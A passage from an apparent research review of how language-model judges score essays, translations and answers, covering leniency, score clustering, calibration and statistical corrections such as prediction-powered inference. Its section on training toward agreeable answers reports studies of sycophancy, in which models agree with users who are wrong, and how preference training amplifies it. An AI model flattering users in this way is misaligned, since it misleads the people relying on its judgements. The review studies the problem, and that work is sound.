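Here q(y) is the estimated share of human scores equal to y, and p(y) is the share of the model's scores equal to y. Suppose 60% of the model's scores and 20% of human scores are 8s, while 5% of the model's scores and 15% of human scores are 5s. Each 8 then has a weight of 1/3 and each 5 a weight of 3. If the samples for one translation are nine 8s and one 5, the plain average is 7.7 and the weighted average is 6.5. The method can lower inflated scores, but it also gives a single unusual sample a lot of influence.

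On the translations, calibration lowered kurtosis for all four models. It raised Llama 3's correlation with human scores from 0.35 to 0.38 but lowered Mistral's from 0.20 to 0.15. On the grammar corrections, it raised Mistral's correlation from 0.25 to 0.30 but lowered Llama 3's from 0.18 to 0.02.

Changing the score range worked best, though no single range suited every model. These are the results for the grammar corrections:

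| | Kurtosis, 1–5 | Kurtosis, 0–9 | Kurtosis, 1–100 | Correlation, 1–5 | Correlation, 0–9 | Correlation, 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | −0.58 | 1.03 | 5.38 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.95 | 8.49 | 12.09 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 3.51 | 2.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2 7B | 2.13 | 2.20 | 4.63 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Mistral did equally well on the 1–5 and 1–100 scales, although its kurtosis was six times as high on the longer one. Less clustering therefore doesn't guarantee better scores. Sato and colleagues recommend choosing the range for each model and task using some human-scored items.

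*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with six small judges, some of them newer. It compared five scoring ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, in 30 combinations of model and dataset, and each range gave the best rank correlation in at least one.

### Clustering in newer models

The four models in the before-and-after study date from 2023 and 2024, and no published study seems to have repeated it with current models. Newer post-trained models still cluster their scores, but not all in the same way. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 models gave scores close to 10 most of the time, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b used much of the scale.

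Scores can also cluster below the top of the scale. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), four numbers (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70.2% of a DeepSeek model's scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and one of them, 45, is below the midpoint. Two randomly chosen scores would therefore be the same at least 12% of the time, which is the rate for a scale with about eight equally common values.

The closest comparison with newer base models concerns yes-or-no judgements. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) had six open models judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI system, before and after post-training. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activations separated the two kinds of text much better than the models' answers did. Post-training reduced the answers' ability to separate the texts by an average of 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no separation. But it corrected several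 base models' poor answers about whether negated statements were true.

The study doesn't test numeric scores, so it can't confirm the clustering. But it shows that post-training can improve or worsen how a model turns its internal information into an answer. A model might likewise give two essays the same score even though its activations distinguish them.

### Estimates of who earns more than $50,000

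Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, studied a similar change in probabilities. They gave 17 models ten facts about a person from US census data, such as age and occupation, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. These facts don't settle the answer, so a good model should often be unsure. The researchers calculated a risk score from the probabilities of the two answer options:

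risk score = P(above) / [P(above) + P(below)]

The base models' risk scores were mostly near 0.5, while post-trained models often gave scores near 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B's over-confidence, measured as the average probability of its preferred answer minus its accuracy, rose from −0.07 to +0.22 after post-training. Its ability to rank people by their chance of a high income stayed the same, so post-training made its probabilities more extreme without making them more informative.

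Over-confident scores can be too low as well as too high, so over-confidence isn't the same as overestimation. For example, a risk score of 0.02 is too low for members of a group in which 20% earn more than $50,000, and 0.98 is too high for members of a group in which 80% do. Both scores are over-confident, but the average over both groups could still be about right.

The result also depended on the form of the question. Most post-trained models were much better calibrated when the researchers asked for a probability between 0 and 1. GPT-4o's average calibration error fell from 0.18 to 0.08, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.24 to 0.05. In this format, the base models were more over-confident than the post-trained ones. Scoring also requires a number, so the extreme probabilities on multiple-choice answers may not occur in scoring.

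### The most probable, median and mean score

Even when a model's probabilities are good, the way a researcher turns them into one score can create a bias. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.45 to a score of 8, 0.30 to a score of 6 and 0.25 to a score of 3. The most probable score is 8. The median is 6, because the probability of a 6 or lower is 0.55. The mean is 0.45 × 8 + 0.30 × 6 + 0.25 × 3 = 6.15.

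If the probabilities correctly describe the reference scores of many such items, these are the errors to expect:

| Output | Chance of an exact match | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Mean bias error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (most probable) | 45% | 1.85 | 7.45 | +1.85 |
| 6 (median) | 30% | 1.65 | 4.05 | −0.15 |
| 6.15 (mean) | 0% | 1.67 | 4.03 | 0 |

The median minimises the mean absolute error (MAE). A small increase in the output raises the error for every reference score below it and lowers the error by the same amount for every one above it, so the MAE is lowest when half of the probability is on each side. The mean minimises MSE, which, as shown earlier, is MBE² plus the variance of the errors. The choice of output doesn't affect the variance, and the mean makes the MBE zero.

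The most probable score is too high here because the less likely scores are all lower. If the probabilities were instead 0.45 for a 2, 0.30 for a 4 and 0.25 for a 7, the most probable score would be 2 and the mean would be 3.85, so using the most probable score would underestimate by 1.85 points. Using the most probable score exaggerates whichever end of the scale the model favours, so it will usually push scores up for a model whose scores cluster at 8.

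Taking the mean removes only the error from this choice. If a model wrongly assigns a probability of 0.95 to a score of 8, the mean will also be close to 8.

### Regression-aware inference

Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, turned these rules into a method. They sampled 16 answers from a model, then took the mean to get a low squared error or the median to get a low absolute error. They tested the method on Google's PaLM 2 models, which rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5 and predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews.

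| PaLM 2 model | Sentence similarity, RMSE with the most likely tokens | RMSE with the mean | Amazon reviews, MAE with the most likely tokens | MAE with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1.078 | 1.028 | 0.495 | 0.474 |
| Small | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.301 | 0.285 |
| Large | 0.628 | 0.610 | 0.294 | 0.291 |

The errors fell by 1% to 5%, with the smallest drop for the large model. Larger models sometimes concentrated their probability on fewer answers, which leaves less difference between the three outputs. The results don't show whether the original scores were too high.

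Later work has mostly confirmed that the mean is more useful than the most probable score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether four models gave the higher score to whichever of two answers humans preferred. The mean was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 cases, including some in which the model compared the answers directly. Liu and colleagues also found that the mean usually had a higher rank correlation with human scores.

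But most of this advantage may come from breaking ties, which is not evidence for or against leniency. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9 without writing any reasoning, using the mean instead of the most probable score raised its accuracy from 84% to 88%. The most probable scores were tied for 17% of the pairs, and Wang and colleagues counted each tie as half right. The mean picked the better answer in 72% of those pairs. Breaking the ties therefore added about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, which is nearly all of the gain.

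Written reasoning reduces the difference between the mean and the most probable score. When GPT-4o explained its judgement first, the standard deviation of its score probabilities fell from about 10% of the scale's length to 4%. The choice between the mean and the most probable score may therefore matter less for the many current models that reason before scoring.

*Decoding-based Regression* (2025) points out that a model can occasionally write a number that is far too large, which can dominate the mean of several samples. If nine samples are 8 and one is 80, the mean is 15.2. On a fixed scale, discarding or capping such values avoids the problem.

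Researchers have since built the same idea into training. Ordinary training rewards a model only for the probability it gives the correct number, regardless of whether the remaining probability falls on nearby or distant numbers. Regression-aware training instead penalises the distance between the expected score and the correct one. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) combines this method with written reasoning, and *REAL* (2026) extends it to reinforcement learning.

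### Favourable ratings in training text

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that GPT-5-mini may have rated chief executives highly because models learn leniency from human writing. Staff appraisals and public writing about leaders tend to be positive and to avoid very harsh judgements, so a model without better information may give similarly positive ratings. This would also explain why GPT-5-mini wasn't lenient toward the online workers, since it had a measured result for each of them.

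Some indirect evidence suggests that such habits can survive post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma kept different preferences between two groups of value words even after training on the same preference data. More preference data reduced the difference, but the base model's influence could remain substantial. The experiment covers only two kinds of values and two base models, and it doesn't measure leniency.

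Conference reviews are a problem for the explanation because machine-learning conferences publish many of their scores, yet many models give papers much higher ones. Reviews could be too small a part of the training text to matter, or general praise for published papers could outweigh them. The base models in the study by Sato and colleagues also didn't cluster at 8, but this is weak evidence because they understood the task poorly.

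A direct test would be to train copies of the same model on text with different proportions of high and low ratings, then compare their average scores. Without such a test, the explanation is still conjecture.

### Training toward agreeable answers

Several peer-review and health researchers blame leniency on post-training that rewards agreeable answers. There is good evidence that training can make models sycophantic, meaning they agree with users even when the users are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains this mathematically. If the people who compare answers tend to prefer ones that accept the user's premise, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly. Training against that reward model then makes agreement more common.

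*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested part of this process by training models. An LLM judge rewarded answers that either emphasised or suppressed prosocial values for which its preferences favoured sycophantic answers. Rewarding emphasis on these values increased sycophancy consistently. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it, so the result doesn't mean that all training toward kindness makes a model more sycophantic.

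*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) locates the parts of a model that pass on a user's stated opinion. The base model already had these parts, but the ten strongest in the post-trained model had more than twice the effect they had before post-training. Post-training therefore seems to strengthen an existing tendency rather than create a new one.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), models answered personality and values questionnaires before and after instruction tuning. Scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points on the rating scale. But the models were rating themselves, and a model that rates itself as kinder may not grade essays more generously.

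The link from sycophancy to leniency is conjecture. Giving a high score is sycophantic only if the user wants one, and most scoring prompts don't say who wrote the item. Post-trained models also gave most of the low essay scores described earlier, and GPT-5.4 scored conference papers lower than human reviewers did. General agreeableness should have raised those scores too. A more direct test would be to have a model score the same essay twice, presented once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's.

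### Text that the model finds probable

A model may also give higher scores to text that it could easily have written itself. The usual measure of how predictable a text is for a model is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to token i. Fluent, conventional text usually has low perplexity.

*大規模言語モデルにおける評価バイアスの尤度に基づく緩和* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024), a Japanese paper on reducing evaluation bias, directly compared text probability with signed error. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B scored short descriptions of data and corrections of English grammar. The more probable a text was, the more the models tended to overrate it. The rank correlation between log-probability and signed error was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 on the descriptions, and 0.43 and 0.21 on the corrections.

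Score compression is unlikely to explain why the models overrated more probable texts. If those texts are usually better, compression would make a model underrate them. Length might explain some of the overrating. The researchers used the log-probability of the whole text, which is usually higher for shorter texts, so the models may partly have been overrating short ones. Models also overrated short essays.

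Ohi and colleagues then added eight strongly biased examples, with their human scores, to the prompt. The overall correlation between probability and signed error fell for both models on both tasks, most clearly for Llama 2 on the descriptions, from 0.17 to 0.02. Agreement with human scores also improved. The experiment shows that examples can weaken the pattern, but it doesn't show that text probability caused it.

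The best causal evidence that lower perplexity raises scores comes from search systems. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) used a language model to rewrite documents at different temperatures while keeping their meaning. Versions with lower perplexity got higher relevance scores from the retrieval model ANCE. However, rewriting can change more than perplexity, and results from a retrieval model may not apply to LLM judges.

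Studies give mixed support to the idea that LLM judges favour text by related models because that text is more probable. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that accounting for text probability reduced the measured preference by 61%. The researchers warn that this does not mean probability causes 61% of the preference, because the more probable text may also be better. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares only texts with similarly low perplexity. Judges still clearly favoured their own answers on programming tasks (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no preference), but barely on health questions (1.03).

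Even if models give more probable text higher scores, this would affect some items more than others and wouldn't by itself make the average too high. It could help explain why models score polished conference papers generously and English learners' essays severely, since learners' unusual phrasing is less predictable. No study described here has tested this by rewriting the essays in more conventional English and scoring them again.

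## Trials of correcting the scores

Researchers can remove most of a model's average bias by calibrating its scores against human scores for a small set of items, but the corrected scores of individual items often remain far from the human ones. If a model scores every item one point too high, subtracting a point from each score corrects them all. If its scores fall in too narrow a range, they need to be stretched or given new boundaries between the score levels. None of these adjustments helps when the model and the human raters disagree about which items are better. Researchers can therefore test what kind of error a model makes by measuring how much each adjustment lowers the error.

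### Subtracting the average error

After the pre-registered part of the essay audit, Sunkavalli tested three corrections on the Brazilian essays. Each of 200 trials fitted the corrections to at most 100 human-scored essays and measured the error on 400 others. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), averaged over the models.

| Correction | Human-scored essays used | RMSE (out of 1,000) |
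|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Average offset | 10 | 167 |
| Average offset | 30 | 162 |
| Average offset | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile map | 100 | 178 |

An offset estimated from ten essays gave most of the improvement. Its standard error is about 50 points (160 / √10), but errors add as squares, so this raises the RMSE by only about 8 points.

Subtracting a model's average error (MBE) helps more when a constant shift makes up more of its error, because mean squared error equals MBE² plus the variance of the errors. Subtraction would lower the RMSE of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe of the twelve models, from 243 to about 153, making it the most accurate. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient model, had an average error of just 30 points, so its RMSE would fall only from 183 to about 181, and it would become the least accurate.

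Most of the remaining error comes from disagreement between the models and the human scorers about particular essays. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and their correlation with the models' scores averaged about 0.52. Even the best straight-line correction would therefore leave an RMSE of 180 × √(1 − 0.52²), or about 154 points, which matches the result in the table. Fitting the line to more human-scored essays would not reduce this error much. A program that gave every essay the human average would have an RMSE of about 180. The uncorrected models did worse than that, and the corrected ones did only somewhat better.

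The equipercentile map is more flexible. It matches scores by percentile, so an essay at the 80th percentile of the model's scores gets the human score at the 80th percentile. Sunkavalli attributes the map's larger error to overfitting to chance features of the 100 essays. But the map would do about as badly with unlimited data, because it gives the corrected scores the same spread as the human scores. At a correlation of 0.52, that leaves an error of 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.52)), or about 176 points. The best straight line has a lower error because it keeps uncertain scores near the average. Its corrected scores are therefore still compressed, with only about half the spread of the human scores.

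The better choice depends on how people use the scores. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. An offset from 100 essays reduced the wrongful fails to 10% but raised the wrongful passes to 16%, so the total fell from 57% to 26%. The straight line gave the same figures. With the equipercentile map, each kind of error was 14%. The total was slightly higher, at 28%, but the right number of students would pass, though many of them would be the wrong students. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models should decide alone who passes.

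The English essays have more reliable reference scores. For the first set, the pass mark was 4 out of 6 and one trained rater's scores were the reference. The uncorrected models wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, compared with 4% for the other trained rater.

### Cut-points and essay length

Rangel and Davalos tried a correction for compression. They used human-scored essays to set five cut-points, the boundaries between the six score levels. They first placed the cut-points so that the share of essays at each score matched the human scores, then moved them one at a time to raise agreement (QWK). They repeated this on 40 random splits of the 1,000 essays, each time measuring agreement on the essays not used to set the cut-points.

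| Method | QWK, 25 human-scored essays | QWK, 100 essays | QWK, 400 essays | Off by two points or more (100 essays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncorrected | 0.540 | 0.575 | 0.590 | 6.6% |
| Best model with cut-points | 0.496 | 0.538 | 0.601 | 19.6% |
| Average of three models with cut-points | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.643 | 10.2% |
| Essay length alone | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.706 | 6.1% |
| Three models and essay length | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.771 | 3.2% |

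(The first row changes because the researchers used the human-scored essays to pick the best model.)

Cut-points did little for a single model because it gives whole numbers, mostly 2, 3 and 4. If it gives a 4 to essays that deserve a 4 and to essays that deserve a 5, a cut-point can only move all of them up or none. With 100 human-scored essays, the corrected model gave a 5 or 6 to 53% of the essays that humans had scored that high, up from 9%. But errors of two points or more became three times as common, because stretching the scale also enlarged the model's mistakes about particular essays.

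An average of three models has more possible values, so cut-points can separate more essays. The last method also adds essay length. In one trial, the formula was:

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × average model score + 1.39 × log(number of words)

All three models gave one 610-word essay a 3. The formula raised this to about 3.7. That lay between the cut-points 3.43 and 4.08, so the corrected score was 4, one point below the human score of 5.

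With 100 human-scored essays, this method's QWK of 0.758 was about the same as the agreement between human raters (0.745). Rangel and Davalos conclude that calibration, not model capacity, limits scoring without examples. Their results only partly support this. Essay length alone agreed with the human raters better than the three models' corrected scores did, so much of the gain came from adding information the models had given little weight, not from rescaling their scores. The researchers advise against using length for important decisions because it can reward padding.

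### Correcting a pass rate

When a judge only accepts or rejects answers, its error rates are enough to correct the pass rate. Lee and colleagues use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It solves the earlier pass-rate equation for the true share of correct answers:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

As before, p is the pass rate, q1 is the judge's sensitivity and q0 is its specificity. In the earlier example, where p = 0.54, q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, the corrected share is (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.6, or 40%, which is the true share.

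In practice, researchers have to estimate q0 and q1 from answers that humans have also checked. The corrected share then has a variance of approximately:

[p(1 − p) / n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0) / m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1) / m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

The judge marks n answers, and humans check m0 incorrect and m1 correct ones. Judging more answers reduces only the part of the variance that depends on n. The whole variance is divided by the square of Youden's J, so a weak judge makes the corrected score very uncertain. A one-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes an error of 1.7 points in the corrected score when J is 0.6, and 11 points when J is 0.09.

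Suppose humans check 200 random answers and find 120 incorrect and 80 correct, while the judge marks a very large number of answers. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 31% to 49%. The 200 human checks alone would give a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the researcher would do better to ignore the judge in this case.

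Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected result to be more precise than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another test, AlpacaEval.

### Correcting an average score

For numeric scores, researchers can use prediction-powered inference. Human raters score a random sample of the items, and the average signed error on that sample corrects the average for all of them:

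corrected average = model's average on all items − average signed error on the human-scored items

Suppose a model gives 10,000 items an average score of 7.4. Human raters score 200 of them, and the model's scores for those 200 are on average 0.9 points higher than the human scores. The corrected average is 7.4 − 0.9 = 6.5.

The standard error is approximately:

√(s_m² / n + s_e² / m)

Here s_m is the standard deviation of the model's scores on all n items, and s_e is the standard deviation of the signed errors on the m human-scored ones. If s_m is 1 and s_e is 1.5, the standard error is 0.11 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.3 to 6.7. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 human-scored items, so scoring more items with the model would hardly narrow the interval.

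If the human scores have a standard deviation of 2, the 200 human scores alone would give a standard error of 0.14. Matching the precision of the corrected average would take about 350 human scores, so the model adds as much precision here as about 150 more human scores would. But if the model's errors varied more than the human scores do, using the model would make the result less precise. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the model's scores a weight between 0 and 1, which it estimates from the data.

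Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested the method in simulations with small samples. When the squared correlation between human and model scores was 0.4, adding the model's scores was equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human scores. Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use if the squared correlation is below 0.2, and sets a minimum of 15 human-scored items. These items must also be a random sample. If humans score only the items where the model looks wrong, the average error, and therefore the correction, will be unrepresentative.

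The correction is still needed when a model's scores agree closely with human ratings. In the simulations, significance tests on raw five-point scores were most likely to find a false difference at agreement levels between 0.80 and 0.90 on measures such as QWK. A plausible reason is that an accurate judge has little random error, so even a small bias toward one group of items becomes statistically significant.

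The same method works for pass rates. In the example above, the judge's MBE is +14 points, and subtracting it from 54% again gives 40%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance for this case. With 200 human checks and a very large number of judged answers, the variance is (0.22 − 0.14²) / 200, where 0.22 is the share of wrong judgements. The standard error is 3.2 points, compared with 4.7 for the Rogan–Gladen formula.

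None of these corrections removes the error from an individual score. In the numeric example, subtracting 0.9 from each score would centre the errors on zero but leave their standard deviation at 1.5, so an item the model scored 8 might deserve a 5 or a 9.

A corrected average can be right even when the judge's scores contribute nothing to it. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges' scores with workers' ratings. Recalibration reduced the average bias to at most 0.003 for every judge setup with nearly complete data. Correcting the share of ratings at 7 or above reduced the overall error to at most 0.1 percentage points. Using a constant instead of the judge's scores worked about as well. The judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the workers' ratings, so combining them with a small human-scored sample could narrow the uncertainty by no more than about 4%.

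The same audit shows that scores with a correct average can still give a wrong pass rate. After the researchers calibrated the scores to predict the average rating, the share at 7 or above was typically off by 10.7 percentage points. Scores calibrated this way stay close to the average, as did those from the straight line in the essay audit, so too few reach a high cut-off.

### Votes and vetoes among agreeable judges

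Jain and colleagues tried several remedies for the 14 judges that accepted most of the invalid comments on student code. They wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments were valid. Except in the last row, the table gives the largest error across the six models whose comments experts had labelled.

| Method | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
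| Majority vote with repaired data | 4.8 |
| Veto by four judges, repaired data | 2.8 |
| Regression on five labelled sets | 1.2 |

The majority vote did badly at first because 9.7% of the judgements were missing, mostly due to formatting mistakes. A comment needed eight votes to count as valid, so each missing vote made rejection more likely. Matching up misformatted answers reduced the missing share to 3.5%.

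The veto marks a comment as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. It still accepted 69% of the invalid comments, and it rejected 4.5% of the valid ones. Because about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled, and the estimates of the share of valid comments were close. If half of the comments were invalid, the same error rates would make the estimate 32 percentage points too high. The researchers also used the expert labels to choose the threshold of four, so the veto needs human data too.

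The regression applies the pass-rate equation to every pair of a judge and a model, and estimates 14 true shares and 28 judge error rates from the 196 observed pass rates. Expert labels for some models keep the solution from reproducing the judges' bias. Without any labels, the error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's comments made the regression as accurate as the veto, and labels for five models' comments reduced the error to 1.2 points.

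That figure is an average of tests on one remaining model at a time, so it isn't directly comparable with the largest of six errors. The six true shares were also similar, mostly between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing each model's share from the average of the other five, without any judges, would have given an average error of about 2.3 points. The regression beat this guess, but by much less than its advantage over a single judge suggests. Labelling five models' comments took the experts an estimated 200 hours.

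### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making several guesses and averaging them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether this also works for language models. In one November 2026 experiment, four models answered probability questions with known answers. Some questions required updating a base rate with new evidence. Others gave the same facts as either success rates or failure rates, to see whether the wording changed the answer.

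| Prompt | Mean absolute error, updating | Mean absolute error, wording | Gap between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

(All figures are in percentage points.)

Asking for several estimates made the models less accurate at updating but nearly eliminated the effect of wording. Asking them to weight each estimate by its likelihood increased both kinds of error. When Jhang ignored the weights and took a plain average of the same estimates, the updating error changed by only about 0.05 points, so that error grew mainly because the request for weights changed the estimates themselves. Having the models work through the arithmetic gave the best results on every measure, but most scoring tasks involve no arithmetic.

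These errors don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, but an earlier part of the study does. Models read that an outcome had happened and then gave its probability, so any answer below 100% was too low. Compared with a single estimate, a weighted average of five increased the shortfall by 10.7 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5. An average can't reach 100% unless every estimate in it does, which may explain the larger shortfall. Averaging could also pull scores away from either end of a rating scale, adding to compression.

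### When a correction stops holding

Every correction assumes that some property of the judge's errors is the same for the human-scored items and the rest. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average error is the same, while the Rogan–Gladen formula assumes only that the judge's error rates, q0 and q1, are the same.

The judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 overestimates the share of correct answers by 14 points when 40% of the human-checked answers are correct. If 90% of the answers in a later batch are correct, the judge passes 84% of the batch. Subtracting the earlier 14-point error gives 70%, which is further from the true 90% than the uncorrected 84%. The Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the true share: (0.84 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 90%.

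That advantage disappears if the error rates change too, as they can when a different model writes the answers. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's raw judgements put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen formula, using the same error rates for both models, put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. PPI++, using separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends estimating Youden's J separately for each model before sharing a correction between them, and making weaker claims when J is low.

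A new version of the judge can also make a correction out of date. An offset fitted to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would leave Sonnet 4.6's scores for the Brazilian essays 133 points too low. Calibrating each version on its own set of 100 human-scored essays removed this gap on average. Sunkavalli estimates that a single school calibrating this way would usually get an adjustment within 13 points of the right one.

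New kinds of items cause similar problems. A correction fitted to Llama 3.3 70B's slightly lenient scores for the Brazilian essays would have lowered its English scores, which were already too low. Rangel and Davalos fitted their method to six essay topics and applied it to the seventh. The average QWK was 0.74, but for essays about car-free cities it was 0.63, compared with 0.70 for the uncorrected model. Those essays were the longest in the sample, and the relation between length and score on the other topics didn't hold for them.

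A school can check whether a new version of a model scores differently, without new human scores, by having the old and new versions score the same essays. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four largest shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.
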